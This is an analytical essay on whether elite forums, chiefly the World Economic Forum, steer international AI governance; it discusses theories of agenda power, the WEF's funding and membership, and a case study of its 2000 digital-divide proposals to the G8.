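# Do elite multistakeholder forums steer the international AI governance agenda?

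## What these forums are and how their influence can be shown

An elite multistakeholder forum is an invitation-only body where leaders from business, government and other sectors discuss public policy, but it cannot make binding rules. Ministers, company heads, officials of international organisations and a smaller number of academics and campaigners attend. They leave mostly with ideas and contacts, and sometimes with a draft. People disagree sharply about how much this matters. Some believe these forums effectively govern the world, while others see them as expensive conferences. The disagreement is hard to settle without agreed terms and a way to distinguish influence from attendance.

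### Three forums

The best-known example is the World Economic Forum (WEF), a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva. Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy, founded it in 1971 as the European Management Forum, where European managers could learn American methods. It first invited political leaders to its January 1974 meeting and took its present name in 1987, according to Christina Garsten and Adrienne Sörbom's *Discreet Power* (2018), which draws on several years of fieldwork in and around the WEF's events. Large companies pay for its work as partners, and its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) puts their number at a record 973. Nearly 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries attended its 2026 annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland.

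The World Economic Forum (WEF) used to describe its mission as engaging leaders "to shape global, regional and industry agendas". The WEF's *Our institutional framework* (2026) describes a more modest role, "to facilitate shared understanding". The older phrase plainly states an intention to shape agendas, but neither phrase is evidence of what the organisation achieves.

The Bilderberg Meetings, which began in 1954, are far smaller and more private. About 130 people from Europe and North America attend each year, roughly a third of them from politics and government. According to Bilderberg Meetings' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a steering committee picks the guests, nobody can apply, and participants pass no resolutions, take no votes and issue no closing statement. The organisers publish the guest list and main topics a few days beforehand and very little afterwards.

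The Munich Security Conference has dealt with defence and foreign policy since 1963. It is a private event, though so many heads of government attend that it resembles an official summit. A foundation runs it, and its donors include the German and Bavarian governments and the energy company EnBW, as the German information site deutschland.de explains in *The most important security policy forum* (2026). The organisers broadcast most of the debates and say openly that they want to draw attention to issues that "might not yet be on the top of the security ...".

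All three use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak freely, but it also means that the best evidence of influence, a record of who persuaded whom, usually does not exist. Outsiders therefore have to rely on documents dated before and after the meeting.

### Multistakeholder and multilateral governance

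Multilateral governance is decision-making among states, usually through treaties or international organisations. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Michal Natorski, 2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles that set out proper conduct for a whole class of actions. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and experts take part alongside governments.

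In practice, the difference is that a state sits in the United Nations General Assembly because it is a state, while a company sits in a multistakeholder forum because an organiser judged it to be affected, expert or useful. Another organiser might have judged differently.

Critics fear that the second arrangement will displace the first. The Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism*, a report in the research group's *State of Power 2016* series, uses as its main example the Global Redesign Initiative, for which the WEF convened an international expert group in 2009. The institute argues that the initiative would marginalize intergovernmental decision-making. However, Natorski, who followed AI talks in the UN and elsewhere until mid-2025, found that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and how to carry it out, even though many non-state actors take part and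 the line between them and governments can look blurred.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to, since one concerns an ambition and the other a practice. If Natorski is right about the practice, though, a forum can steer AI governance only when officials with authority take up its ideas.

### Putting an issue on the agenda, and keeping one off

An agenda is the set of problems that official bodies give serious attention to at a given time, along with the ways they describe those problems. The descriptions matter as much as the problems. If one government treats AI as a question of jobs and competitiveness and another treats it as a question of weapons and accidents, they will call different people to testify and write different rules. A forum steers the agenda if, without it, official bodies would have taken up different problems or described them differently.

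The visible way to steer an agenda is to put an issue on it. Robert Dahl, a political scientist who studied power in New Haven around 1960, suggested roughly measuring a person's influence by counting how often that person successfully starts a policy against opposition, blocks a policy that others started, or starts one that nobody opposes.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), objected that counting decisions leaves out half of the subject. People also exercise power when they uphold values and procedures that "keep certain issues out of the public domain". When this succeeds, there is no decision to count. Their best example comes from Dahl's own material on New Haven, where the mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a citizens' commission that neither started nor vetoed any of his proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was almost powerless. Bachrach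 and Baratz pointed out that it might equally have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything its members would dislike. Dahl had noted how skilful the mayor was at guessing what they would accept.

Dahl's partial answer was that a claim about hidden domination still needs testing against concrete decisions, and that none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed in New Haven had hinted at a secret cabal. Bachrach and Baratz replied that domination doesn't require a cabal. Those who dominate may not be aware of it, simply because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position.

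Both sides have a point, but suppression is still hard to show, because silence about an issue is equally consistent with nobody having cared about it. To say with any confidence that a forum kept an issue off the agenda, researchers need to know at least that someone had raised it where the forum's participants could hear it, and that comparable bodies took it up while the forum did not.

Research on campaigning organisations offers an example of such a comparison. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Charli Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners have secured bans on some weapons while at least as many equivalent ones escape scrutiny. Carpenter attributes much of this to the best-connected organisations in a network, more than to states or the people who first raise an issue. The clearest case is autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. Carpenter describes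 it in *The Politics of Advocacy*, an article for World Politics Review. A small group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had been calling for a ban since 2004, but other campaigners had virtually ignored it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for the same ban. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and a UN conference followed.

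Eight years of near-silence ended within weeks of Human Rights Watch adopting the idea, which had originated elsewhere. The timing does not prove that the adoption caused the change, since other things, including the technology, also changed between 2004 and 2012. But Human Rights Watch probably deserves much of the credit.

Carpenter and colleagues asked practitioners in focus groups why charities and campaign groups adopt some issues and not others. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) sorts the answers into five kinds: the qualities of the person promoting the issue, those of the organisation that might adopt it, the wider political context, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When the practitioners judged particular candidate issues, they most consistently cited the issue's nature and relations within the network. An issue can therefore fail because its promoters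 lack the right connections. A forum financed by companies may choose issues on different grounds from charities and campaign groups, but the distinction between originating an issue and adopting it still applies.

### Three kinds of power

In *The World Economic Forum*, an article on the WEF's role in global health, the political economist Desmond McNeill (2023) distinguishes three ways the organisation exerts influence.

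Convening power is the ability to bring decision-makers into one room. In 1992 the South African president, F. W. de Klerk, appeared at Davos with Nelson Mandela and Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the three men's first joint appearance outside their country. Garsten and Sörbom call it a milestone in South Africa's political transition. Formal negotiations had already opened near Johannesburg the previous December, so the Davos meeting may have helped the process along but did not begin it.

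Discursive power is the ability to shape the ideas and words people use to discuss an issue. Schwab popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the current wave of technologies, including AI. Adrian Calmettes and Dominic Pfister (2025), in *Constructing business authority in global governance*, find that governments and international organisations now rely on the concept to justify their policies. They argue that such language does more than label things, because if technology is changing everything at once and companies understand it, then it seems natural for companies to help lead the response. Discursive power is the easiest kind to claim but the hardest to prove, since a government paper may use a phrase to present a policy that the government had chosen for other reasons.

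Entrepreneurial power, the ability to design and launch new organisations or partnerships, leaves better records. An organisation has statutes, founders and a budget, so one can check who wrote what. McNeill's example is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI is a public–private partnership, meaning that governments and private bodies jointly govern or fund it, and the WEF was one of its founding members.

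The three forums differ a good deal on this scale. By its own description, Bilderberg does little more than convene meetings. The Munich conference also publishes an annual report, which gives it some influence on debate. Only the WEF regularly does all three.

### Five tests for steering

Having a power does not show that anyone used it to any effect. Steering is also defined by comparison with a world in which the forum did not exist, which nobody can observe. The sections that follow instead use five tests for each case.

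- Order: who had the idea first? If a ministry had printed the plan before the forum met, the forum did not originate it. As the autonomous weapons case shows, the forum may still have mattered as an adopter, but that is a different and smaller claim.
- Text: did wording or design carry over? Shared words such as "inclusive" or "trustworthy" count for nothing, because everybody uses them. An unusual phrase, a funding formula or a committee structure that reappears in an official document is much harder to put down to chance.
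- Alternatives: would another channel have produced the same result? After comparing six global advocacy efforts, tobacco and alcohol control among them, a researcher writing in Oxfam's *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas* advises looking past the most visible moments to the wider web of people and organisations behind them. This is the test that leaves most room for judgement.
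- Uptake: did officials act? Uptake means a recorded act by an official body, such as a decision, budget or rule, that follows the forum's proposal. Attendance is not uptake. Asked in the European Parliament about Bilderberg, Věra Jourová (2023), in *Answer given by Vice-President Jourová on behalf of the European Commission*, replied that commissioners go to meetings with stakeholders "to broaden their information".
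- Persistence: did it last? A working group that dissolves after a year has changed an agenda briefly at most.

The tests on order, text and alternatives help show whether a forum was the cause, and those on uptake and persistence help show whether there was an effect. A convincing case of steering needs some evidence of both. If officials ignored a proposal that began in a forum, the attempt to steer failed. Officials may also adopt and keep a policy they drafted themselves, in which case the policy succeeded but the forum only provided an audience for it.

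A checklist like this tends to work for proposals and help little with issues that were left out, so Bachrach and Baratz would object that it repeats Dahl's mistake. Testing a claim of exclusion means asking the same questions about the missing issue: whether anyone had raised it with the forum, whether it was dropped between the submissions and the published text, whether other bodies took it up in the same years, and whether officials who relied on the forum also left it out, and for how long. The evidence will usually be thinner, so the conclusions should be weaker.

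### Why a Davos announcement proves little

Some launches at Davos take place outside the WEF's own venue, though journalists and critics often take a Davos launch as a sign that the WEF was behind what was launched. As a writer in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick explains, "we launched our report at the WEF" usually means a nearby hotel conference room full of the speaker's own network. Some sponsors of these side events are not delegates to the annual meeting.

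An announcement from the main stage is a better clue, but it still doesn't establish the cause. On 31 January 1999 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, announced the Global Compact at Davos, an initiative to give companies a larger part in the UN's work. It now has more than 24,000 participants in 160 countries. Calmettes and Pfister see this as the moment when the UN recognised the WEF as a designer of governance models as well as a go-between for public and private actors. The Compact easily meets the tests of uptake and persistence, but the speech alone doesn't establish order or text. Annan would have had good reason to make an appeal to chief executives at Davos, whoever had drafted it. Earlier drafts are needed to tell whether the WEF shaped the Compact or only hosted its announcement, and the same is true of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which was launched at Davos a year later.

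In 2011, a WEF participant who was president of an association of about two hundred companies told Garsten and Sörbom that the WEF is not a place for decisions but "an idea distributor". This is an insider's opinion and a convenient one, but it does describe what an announcement can usually show, which is that an idea had reached Davos.

### Catastrophic AI risk, widening and narrowing

Catastrophic AI risk means the risk that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm, through misuse, accident or the AI's own conduct. Official texts tend to be less precise. The declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which Natorski quotes, warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern. Disinformation can do great damage without coming close to mass death, so one has to read the passage to tell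 whether a document that mentions AI "risks" or even AI "safety" is about catastrophe.

A forum widens attention to catastrophic AI risk if it raises that risk's share of official attention, and narrows it if it lowers that share. The measure is a share because official attention is limited and many AI topics compete for it. Suppose two of the ten paragraphs on AI in a summit declaration concern catastrophic risk, and three of thirty do the following year. The number of paragraphs has risen, but attention has narrowed because the share has fallen from 20 to 10 per cent. A forum could cause this without any hostility to the subject, simply by giving officials a lot of well-prepared material on productivity, skills and investment.

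Forums steer the agenda only if they affect which issues get the attention of governments and international organisations. A dozen Davos panels on catastrophic risk would not widen the agenda if ministers then worked on other issues.

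## Who pays, who is invited and who sets the programme

The WEF decides in advance which companies may pay to take part in Davos, whom to invite and what the panels on AI will discuss, and nobody outside the organisation votes on these decisions.

### What companies pay and what they get

A company that wants to send its chief executive to Davos normally needs a paid membership or partnership as well as an invitation. *Inside Davos' pricey power club* (Lake, 2026) puts the annual fee at about $75,000 for the lowest corporate tier and $758,000 for top-tier "strategic partners". Each delegate also needs a badge, which reportedly cost up to $35,000 in 2025. These figures are approximate because they rest on earlier WEF disclosures and academic research. *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum* (2026), a background dossier from the Austrian Parliament, gives lower fees, from a base of 42,500 Swiss francs to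 about 500,000 for a strategic partner. Those figures seem to come from an older price list.

If all 973 partners paid only the lowest fee in Lake's range, they would bring in about $73 million a year. Some pay ten times as much, so the real sum must be well above that. The WEF also receives registration charges, donations and some government grants. According to the World Economic Forum's *Financial statements* (2026), donors may restrict a gift to a particular purpose. This is probably the most direct way for money to influence what the WEF works on. A gift for a project on AI and jobs, for example, shifts the balance of its work towards that subject without anyone having rejected another.

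In return, partners mostly get access. Lake reports that higher-paying companies can get places on panels, invitations to closed roundtables and seats at small discussions with government officials. The WEF no longer mentions shaping agendas in its mission, but it still does when describing its partners. According to the World Economic Forum's *Strategic Partner Associate*, companies in that tier "shape the agenda at the industry, regional and global level". This is sales material, so the WEF has a reason to exaggerate, but it does show what the WEF thinks companies want to buy.

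Companies also spend heavily on activities around the meeting. Microsoft and McKinsey were among those paying up to $1 million each in 2026 to sponsor a venue used as a base by US government officials. The WEF has tried to capture more of this activity. The Irish Times' *Davos entourages will face 10-fold price increase next year* (2024) reported that the price of badges for staff accompanying official participants would rise from 100 to 1,000 francs in 2025. A WEF spokesperson told Swissinfo that the expanded scheme would recognise partners' "thought leadership outside of the official programme". Davos therefore has an official programme, an accredited programme for partners and independent side events, and only the official programme is a good guide to the WEF's own priorities.

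### Trustees and managers

The Board of Trustees that oversees the World Economic Forum had 28 members in September 2026, according to the forum's annual report. Fifteen hold posts in companies, including two at the investment firm BlackRock, and a sixteenth, former US vice-president Al Gore, chairs an investment company. The heads of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the World Food Programme also sit on the board, as do a Rwandan minister, the president of Singapore and the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. No trustee leads a trade union. None works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though the board includes the heads of Salesforce and Accenture, which both sell AI services.

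The World Economic Forum says that its trustees do not represent personal or professional interests in their board work. A rule like this can stop a trustee from lobbying for one company, but it can't do much about a board where most people have spent their careers in business and tend to find the same questions important. Bachrach and Baratz's point that a group can dominate unwittingly applies to such a board.

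The WEF's leadership has changed several times since Schwab stood down in 2025 during an inquiry into alleged misconduct. The WEF later cleared him of material wrongdoing. Larry Fink, head of BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug company Roche, took over as interim co-chairs. Børge Brende, the president and chief executive, resigned in early 2026 over links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026), a Reuters report. In the WEF's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026), the co-chairs named Alois Zwinggi interim head, and by September the WEF had dropped "interim" from the title.

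On 4 December 2026 the WEF's trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank. She has been a trustee for years, so the new chair would come from the existing board. Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) gives the second half of March 2027 as her starting date, and Fink and Hoffmann remain in place until then. The bank's ethics committee still has to assess the move.

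Zwinggi and the managing directors run the organisation day to day. Below them are a head of event editorial, Sheikh Tanjeb Islam, and the heads of the organisation's eleven centres, including Cathy Li at the Centre for AI Excellence. Staff at this level probably have more say over a particular AI session than any trustee.

### Who gets in

An internal staff group checks the "suitability and eligibility" of partners and members. According to the Austrian dossier, the typical member company has annual sales of more than $5 billion, though the threshold varies by industry and region. A university laboratory or a small charity can't join this way and depends on an invitation from the WEF. A similar reliance on hand-picked participants caused trouble when the WEF moved into internet governance.

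A week before the 2026 meeting, the World Economic Forum's *A Spirit of Dialogue Brings Record Numbers of World Leaders to Davos* (2026) announced the expected attendance:

- 400 political leaders, a record, including close to 65 heads of state and government
- nearly 850 chief executives and company chairs
- almost 100 technology pioneers and "unicorns", which are private start-ups worth more than $1 billion.

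The last group comes closest to a count of AI companies, but it also includes companies working on other technologies and leaves out the largest companies. Lake's list of prominent guests included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

The Austrian dossier has a fuller breakdown for 2025. About 1,600 of the nearly 3,000 participants came from business and somewhat more than 130 were researchers from universities and think tanks, a ratio of roughly twelve to one. These counts don't measure influence, since one respected scientist may sway a minister more than fifty executives would. But a minister who spends four days in Davos will hear what companies think about AI without trying, and will have to look harder for anyone who studies it independently.

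The WEF also controls little of its own convening power, as attendance in 2025 and 2026 shows. In 2025 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was the only leader from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to come to Davos. A year later the WEF expected six of the seven. Donald Trump had decided to attend in person, and other leaders had urgent business with the United States, for which Davos was a convenient meeting place. The WEF's own procedures are unlikely to explain the increase.

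### How a subject becomes a session

World Economic Forum (WEF) employees put the programme together and talk to partners all year through the centres and industry groups. The WEF's *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures* lists "value delivery to partners" at gatherings among the year's priorities, and partner retention among its aims. The WEF also uses AI agents to help plan sessions and tailor its dealings with each partner.

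Staff may learn what partners want to discuss and plan accordingly, as any conference organiser would. This seems more likely than a partner buying a topic, which the evidence here does not prove. The effect on the agenda could still be large, because a subject that no partner raises needs an employee to champion it, and the employee has little to gain from doing so. Outsiders can rarely check whether a missing subject was ever proposed, because they see the finished programme but not the ideas that staff turned down.

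The sessions range from fully public to fully private. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Members Track* reports that livestreams from the 2026 meeting drew 32 million views and that paying subscribers get a further selection. Closed roundtables and private meetings between executives and officials take place in the same week. Researchers can use recordings of public panels to check whether a phrase later turns up in a government paper, but there may be no record of an understanding that a minister and a chief executive reach in a side room. Public sessions therefore provide good evidence of discursive power but little evidence of the private bargaining that many critics of Davos worry about most.

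### Discreet power and its limits

For *Discreet Power*, the social anthropologist Garsten and the sociologist Sörbom tried to get closer to the WEF's private side by interviewing staff and participants and observing events. Their access was partial because the WEF chooses which researchers to admit, and they did some of their work around meetings rather than inside them. The study is stronger on how people at the WEF understand their own influence than on what ministers and executives agreed behind closed doors.

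Garsten and Sörbom found that the WEF is in a fragile position. It has no mandate to carry out its ideas, so it must persuade people who do have authority to adopt them. The researchers call this "discretionary governance". The WEF decides at its own discretion whom to include and which causes to promote, and it does much of the persuading discreetly. An invitation confers status, which people want to keep, and some guests later promote the WEF's ideas in their own organisations.

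Their later article *His Master's Voice?* (2019) asks whether the WEF simply speaks for the companies that finance it. It concludes that companies do use the WEF to amplify their political interests, but the WEF also uses the companies' money and prestige to pursue its own aims, which don't always match those of its funders. One therefore can't predict the WEF's position on AI from its list of partners alone.

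The political scientist Jean-Christophe Graz is more sceptical about how far such influence can reach. *How Powerful Are Transnational Elite Clubs?* (2003) argues that the WEF's power works partly as a social myth, a shared belief that moves people to act whether or not it is accurate. Powerful people go to Davos because they believe it matters, and their presence persuades others that it does. This belief helps members of an elite see themselves as a group with a common outlook. But the club's exclusiveness cuts it off from the wider society whose consent any lasting policy needs, and it provokes opposition. In January 2001, activists held the first World Social Forum in Porto Alegre, Brazil, at the same time as the Davos meeting and in response to it.

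Both accounts start from the WEF's lack of formal authority and differ mainly on how secrecy and selection affect the forum. Garsten and Sörbom see them as tools, while Graz sees them as a weakness too. Both views may be right, but about different kinds of policy. A closed meeting can help where a few executives and regulators can act alone, for example on a voluntary standard for testing AI systems. It helps much less with a law or a treaty, which legislators and voters who were never in Davos can reject. The swing in G7 attendance fits Graz's account fairly well, since a club whose importance depends on who else is coming can lose and regain that importance within a year.

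### The accountability critique

Some critics are less concerned with the size of the WEF's influence than with the fact that nobody can hold it to account. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, makes this argument in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018). In a multilateral body, citizens can in principle remove a government whose delegates make a bad decision. This process is indirect, and it fails in undemocratic countries, but everyone knows how it is supposed to work. In a multistakeholder body, the convener chooses the participants without generally accepted rules, and it is often unclear who is liable if the resulting policy does harm. Companies can also afford to send well-prepared people to every meeting, which most charities and many poor countries cannot.

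Gleckman and the Transnational Institute rely heavily on two documents. The first is *Everybody's Business*, the 600-page final report of the Global Redesign Initiative, which the WEF published in 2010. It proposed treating intergovernmental institutions as the core of a wider system of cooperation, though sometimes not as its most important part. Critics see this as a plan to demote the UN, but defenders can point out that the same passage keeps governments at the centre.

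Few changes can be traced to the report. States did not rewrite the UN Charter or give companies votes in the General Assembly. Organisations that seat companies and governments on the same board did become more common, but the idea was already well established when the report appeared. Gavi dates from 2000, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has a similar structure, from 2002. The report therefore came too late to have started the trend, but it gave it a general theory and a well-known sponsor, which may have made later partnerships easier to defend.

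The second document is the partnership framework that the UN and the WEF signed in June 2019. It covers climate change, health, digital cooperation, gender equality, education and skills, and finance for the UN's development goals. Critics objected that the office of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had agreed to it without a vote by member states. More than 400 organisations eventually signed an open letter asking him to end it.

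This agreement does better on the tests. A UN office is on record as signing it, and its passage on digital cooperation refers to the needs of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", Schwab's own phrase. Its practical terms are more modest. They provide for invitations to Davos and cooperation between the two organisations' staff, but give the WEF no vote in any UN body. Secretaries-general had also been going to Davos long before the agreement, as Annan did in 1999. To show that the framework steered policy, critics would need a UN decision that began as a proposal under it. In a letter that began circulating within months of the signing, they could only warn of such a decision. Natorski's finding that states still controlled the UN's AI talks in 2025 suggests that, at least for AI, the worst of those fears had not come true six years later.

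The World Economic Forum (WEF) generally replies that it brings people together and leaves decisions to others. Its *Our leadership and governance* lists legitimacy, accountability and transparency among the WEF's guiding principles. Auditors examine its accounts under Swiss law. In 2015 the Swiss government recognised it as an "other international body", a status that carries some legal privileges in Switzerland but does not make it an international organisation.

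The inquiry into Schwab shows how far this accountability extends. The trustees had the founder investigated, which is more than many boards would do. But the 37-page report they received in August 2025 was confidential, according to Swissinfo's *The Davos set in decline*. The WEF's managers answer to its trustees, but neither group answers to the people whom policies discussed at Davos might affect.

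The WEF can fairly respond that a conference need not answer to the public as long as governments make the decisions and answer for them. That argument works well for hosting a discussion about AI, but it is weaker when WEF staff and partner companies write the proposal that a government adopts, because the public can then question the minister who signed it but not the people who chose its contents.

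## Drafting proposals for governments: the digital divide and the G8 in 2000

The digital divide is the gap between people or countries that have access to computers and the internet and those that don't. In July 2000 the WEF gave the Japanese government a set of proposals on the subject. Technology and media companies had helped to shape these proposals. Three days later the leaders of the G8, the G7 plus Russia, adopted a charter on the digital divide. Both texts are public, so anyone can compare them proposal by proposal.

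### An invitation from Tokyo

The WEF launched its Global Digital Divide Initiative at the Davos meeting in January 2000. Japan chaired the G8 that year and was preparing to host its summit in Okinawa. According to Nextgov's *Report offers ways to bridge the digital divide*, the prime minister, Keizo Obuchi, commissioned a report from the WEF. Obuchi fell ill in early April and Yoshiro Mori took over, so Obuchi must have made the request in the first months of the year.

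The WEF set up a task force of about a hundred companies, including AOL, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Sony and Toshiba. It met between March and May in Geneva, Rio de Janeiro and Washington. The European Commission, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO) took part as guests or observers. The published list of guests includes no developing-country governments, though much of the resulting advice was for them.

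William Drake, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the text in consultation with the companies. The statement, *From the Global Digital Divide to the Global Digital Opportunity* (Drake, 2000), has nine general principles and ten proposals for the summit, lettered a to j. The WEF announced it on 14 July, and the Japan Times then reported some of its contents.

On 19 July, the day of the formal handover, Mori held a roundtable on information technology at the prime minister's residence. The *Prime Minister's News Update* (2000) of the Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists Schwab among the guests, along with senior figures from Cisco, Sun Microsystems, Sony, Toshiba and Andersen Consulting, all companies in the WEF's task force. Several Japanese ministers also attended. The summit opened two days later, and on 22 July the leaders adopted the G8's *Okinawa Charter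 on Global Information Society*.

### The ten proposals and the charter

In the table below, "partly adopted" means that the G8 took up a proposal's aim but left out a main part, such as the money or the new body. The Dot Force is the Digital Opportunity Taskforce, which the G8 leaders set up in paragraph 18 of the charter.

| Proposal to the G8 | Result | What the charter contains |
|---|---|---|
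| a. Adopt a declaration of principles and a set of practical initiatives | Partly adopted | Many principles, but the Dot Force is the only substantial new initiative |
| b. Create a high-level working group, for three years at first | Partly adopted | The Dot Force, a "high-level Taskforce" with no fixed term, due to report before the next summit (paragraph 18) |
| c. Hold a half-day session on the subject every year, linked to the summit | Absent | Nothing similar |
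| d. Start a special initiative for the least developed countries, with financial help | Absent | Only general remarks on the needs of developing countries |
| e. Ask international institutions to form a coordinating committee | Partly adopted | Support for cooperation and pooled resources, but no committee (paragraphs 17 and 19) |
| f. Pay for teacher training, internet access in schools and libraries, and community centres for at least three years; create a volunteer corps | Partly adopted | Training and community access as priorities for the Dot Force, with no budget and no corps (paragraph 19) |
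| g. Urge developing countries to open telecommunications to competition, following a set of WTO principles from 1997 | Partly adopted | A call for "pro-competitive" policy, without the WTO principles as a model (paragraph 14) |
| h. Expand technical help for new telecommunications regulators | Partly adopted | Policy advice and local training as a priority, but no programme (paragraph 19) |
| i. Start a programme to help developing countries fight computer crime | Absent | Cooperation on computer crime within the G8 and with industry (paragraph 8) |
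| j. Urge developing countries to adopt competitive policies on electronic commerce, and offer technical help and the removal of trade barriers in return | Partly adopted | Principles on electronic commerce and help for small firms, but no offer on trade barriers (paragraphs 7 and 19) |

On this count, the G8 adopted none of the ten proposals in full, took up seven in part and left out three. Some of these classifications are debatable. Proposals a and b could count as fully adopted, since the WEF mainly wanted a declaration and a high-level group, and the G8 produced both. Proposal f could count as left out, because a promise of funding is very different from a list of priorities.

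It is harder to dispute that the G8 leaders kept most of the WEF task force's advice to developing countries but dropped nearly everything that would have required resources or concessions from their own governments. The task force had advised developing countries to open their markets, and the G8 to help them with money, trained people and better access to its own markets. Just before handing over the report, Schwab had called for "commitments in resources". After the summit, IT World Canada reported that the leaders had "failed to agree on any specific action" to narrow the digital divide.

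The companies' draft was therefore more generous to poor countries than the governments' charter, but companies also stood to gain from it. Connecting thousands of schools would have brought orders for equipment makers, and competition in telecommunications would have let foreign operators into markets that state monopolies controlled. The Globalist's sceptical *Global Digital Opportunity Corps* (2000) pointed out that the executives urging Mori to act included the heads of Sony and Toshiba. But the spending proposals fared worst, and they are the ones that should have survived if the companies had been able to dictate the charter.

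The pro-market parts fared better, but this is weak evidence of the WEF's influence because governments already held those views. The United States had been pressing other countries for open electronic commerce since the mid-1990s. Its telecommunications regulator had been helping regulators in Ghana, Peru and four other countries since 1999, which is roughly what proposal h recommends. *G8 chiefs script covers debt relief digital divide* (The Japan Times, 2000) reported that the G7 finance ministers had also agreed before the summit that electronic commerce needed international rules.

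On 14 July Mori announced the largest sum, a package from Japan alone of about $15 billion over five years to help developing countries with information technology. Most of it was loans and export finance for private projects, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Japan's Official Development Assistance White Paper 2006* (2006). Mori had described the package's four parts in a speech on 5 June, six weeks before the WEF's statement, so the statement came too late to prompt the package, though earlier conversations with the companies may have played some role.

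### "Divide" or "opportunity"

The WEF's task force also wanted governments to speak of a "global digital opportunity" instead of a "digital divide". Drake argued in the statement that "digital divide" draws attention to relative inequality, when the quality of life in a country depends on its absolute level of resources. Those levels were rising in many developing countries.

Whether officials see an opportunity or a divide can affect which policies they consider. Suppose that in two years a poor country goes from 1 internet user per hundred people to 3, while a rich one goes from 30 to 50. The poor country has tripled its use of the internet, but the gap has grown from 29 users per hundred to 47. An official who thinks in terms of opportunity will see a success and look for ways to continue it, probably through more of the same market reforms. One who sees a divide will conclude that the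 poor country is falling further behind and may ask who should pay to help it catch up.

The G8 did not make the switch. In the charter, the leaders referred to bridging or closing a divide ten times, counting one heading but not the name of the WEF's initiative. They used "digital opportunity" or "digital opportunities" only twice, once in a heading and once in the full name of the Dot Force. They did call information technology a "tremendous opportunity" for developing countries, but in the next paragraph they warned that the challenge of bridging the divide should not be underestimated and that countries that failed to keep up might be left out.

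The Clinton administration used the phrase before the WEF's task force did. On 2 February 2000, about a month before the task force first met, the administration published a domestic plan titled *From Digital Divide to Digital Opportunity* (The White House, 2000). It included $2 billion in tax incentives over ten years for companies that donated computers, sponsored community technology centres or trained workers. President Clinton used the same words as the title of a tour in April, as The White House's *The Importance of Bridging the Digital Divide and Creating Digital Opportunity* (2000) records. The WEF's statement has the same title, with "global" added twice.

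It is harder to tell where Mori got the argument in his speech of 5 June. In *Address by Prime Minister Yoshiro Mori at the Discussion Group* (2000), he called the digital divide vitally important but wanted people to look at the technology "more positively", as a digital opportunity. That is close to the companies' argument, and their meetings had ended only weeks before. But Mori could just as easily have taken it from Washington, or from Japanese officials who wanted an optimistic theme for their summit.

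The Clinton administration and the WEF also used the words "divide" and "opportunity" differently. The administration used "divide" for the problem and "opportunity" for the goal, so it had no reason to drop either term. The companies wanted "opportunity" to replace "divide". The charter follows the American usage, so the White House is a more likely source for its language than the WEF. Under the test of text, the shared phrase is weak evidence of WEF influence because it was already in official use, and the charter did not adopt the companies' more distinctive argument against the word "divide".

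### Where the Dot Force came from

The Dot Force is the part of the charter most likely to have come from the WEF, since it resembles the working group in proposal b. But there is good evidence that officials were planning such a body before they formally received the proposal. *New Directions in Twenty-First Century Governance* (2000), a forecast of the summit by the University of Toronto political scientist John Kirton, predicts an information technology charter and a new international mechanism on the digital divide. The mechanism would run for a few years under whichever country chaired the G8, and would include international organisations, developing countries and non-governmental organisations. Kirton wrote the forecast nine days before the summit opened, a week before the handover in Tokyo and slightly before the WEF made its recommendations public.

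Kirton's forecast shows that the plan existed by about 12 July, but not who thought of it. The WEF's task force had finished meeting in May, and Japanese officials may well have seen a draft. "A few years" is also fairly close to the three years in proposal b. The order of events therefore doesn't settle the WEF's claim to the Dot Force.

The Dot Force's membership counts against the claim. The companies had imagined a group of G8 governments that would consult business and civil society, "perhaps through advisory groups". Both the mechanism Kirton described and the Dot Force itself had outsiders as full members. Hart, in *The G8 and the Governance of Cyberspace*, considers this mixed membership the Dot Force's main achievement. If so, the group's most important feature went beyond what the WEF had asked for.

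Other organisations had made similar proposals. According to *Romulo to bridge the digital divide* (2000), an article in a Philippine newspaper, the G8 leaders created the Dot Force on the recommendation of the Global Business Dialogue on Electronic Commerce, an association of 72 companies. Roberto Romulo, whom the association soon afterwards chose to lead its digital divide work, had sat at the same roundtable as Schwab on 19 July. On 7 July, ministers at the UN's Economic and Social Council had approved a declaration on information technology and development, which the G8 leaders cited in the charter.

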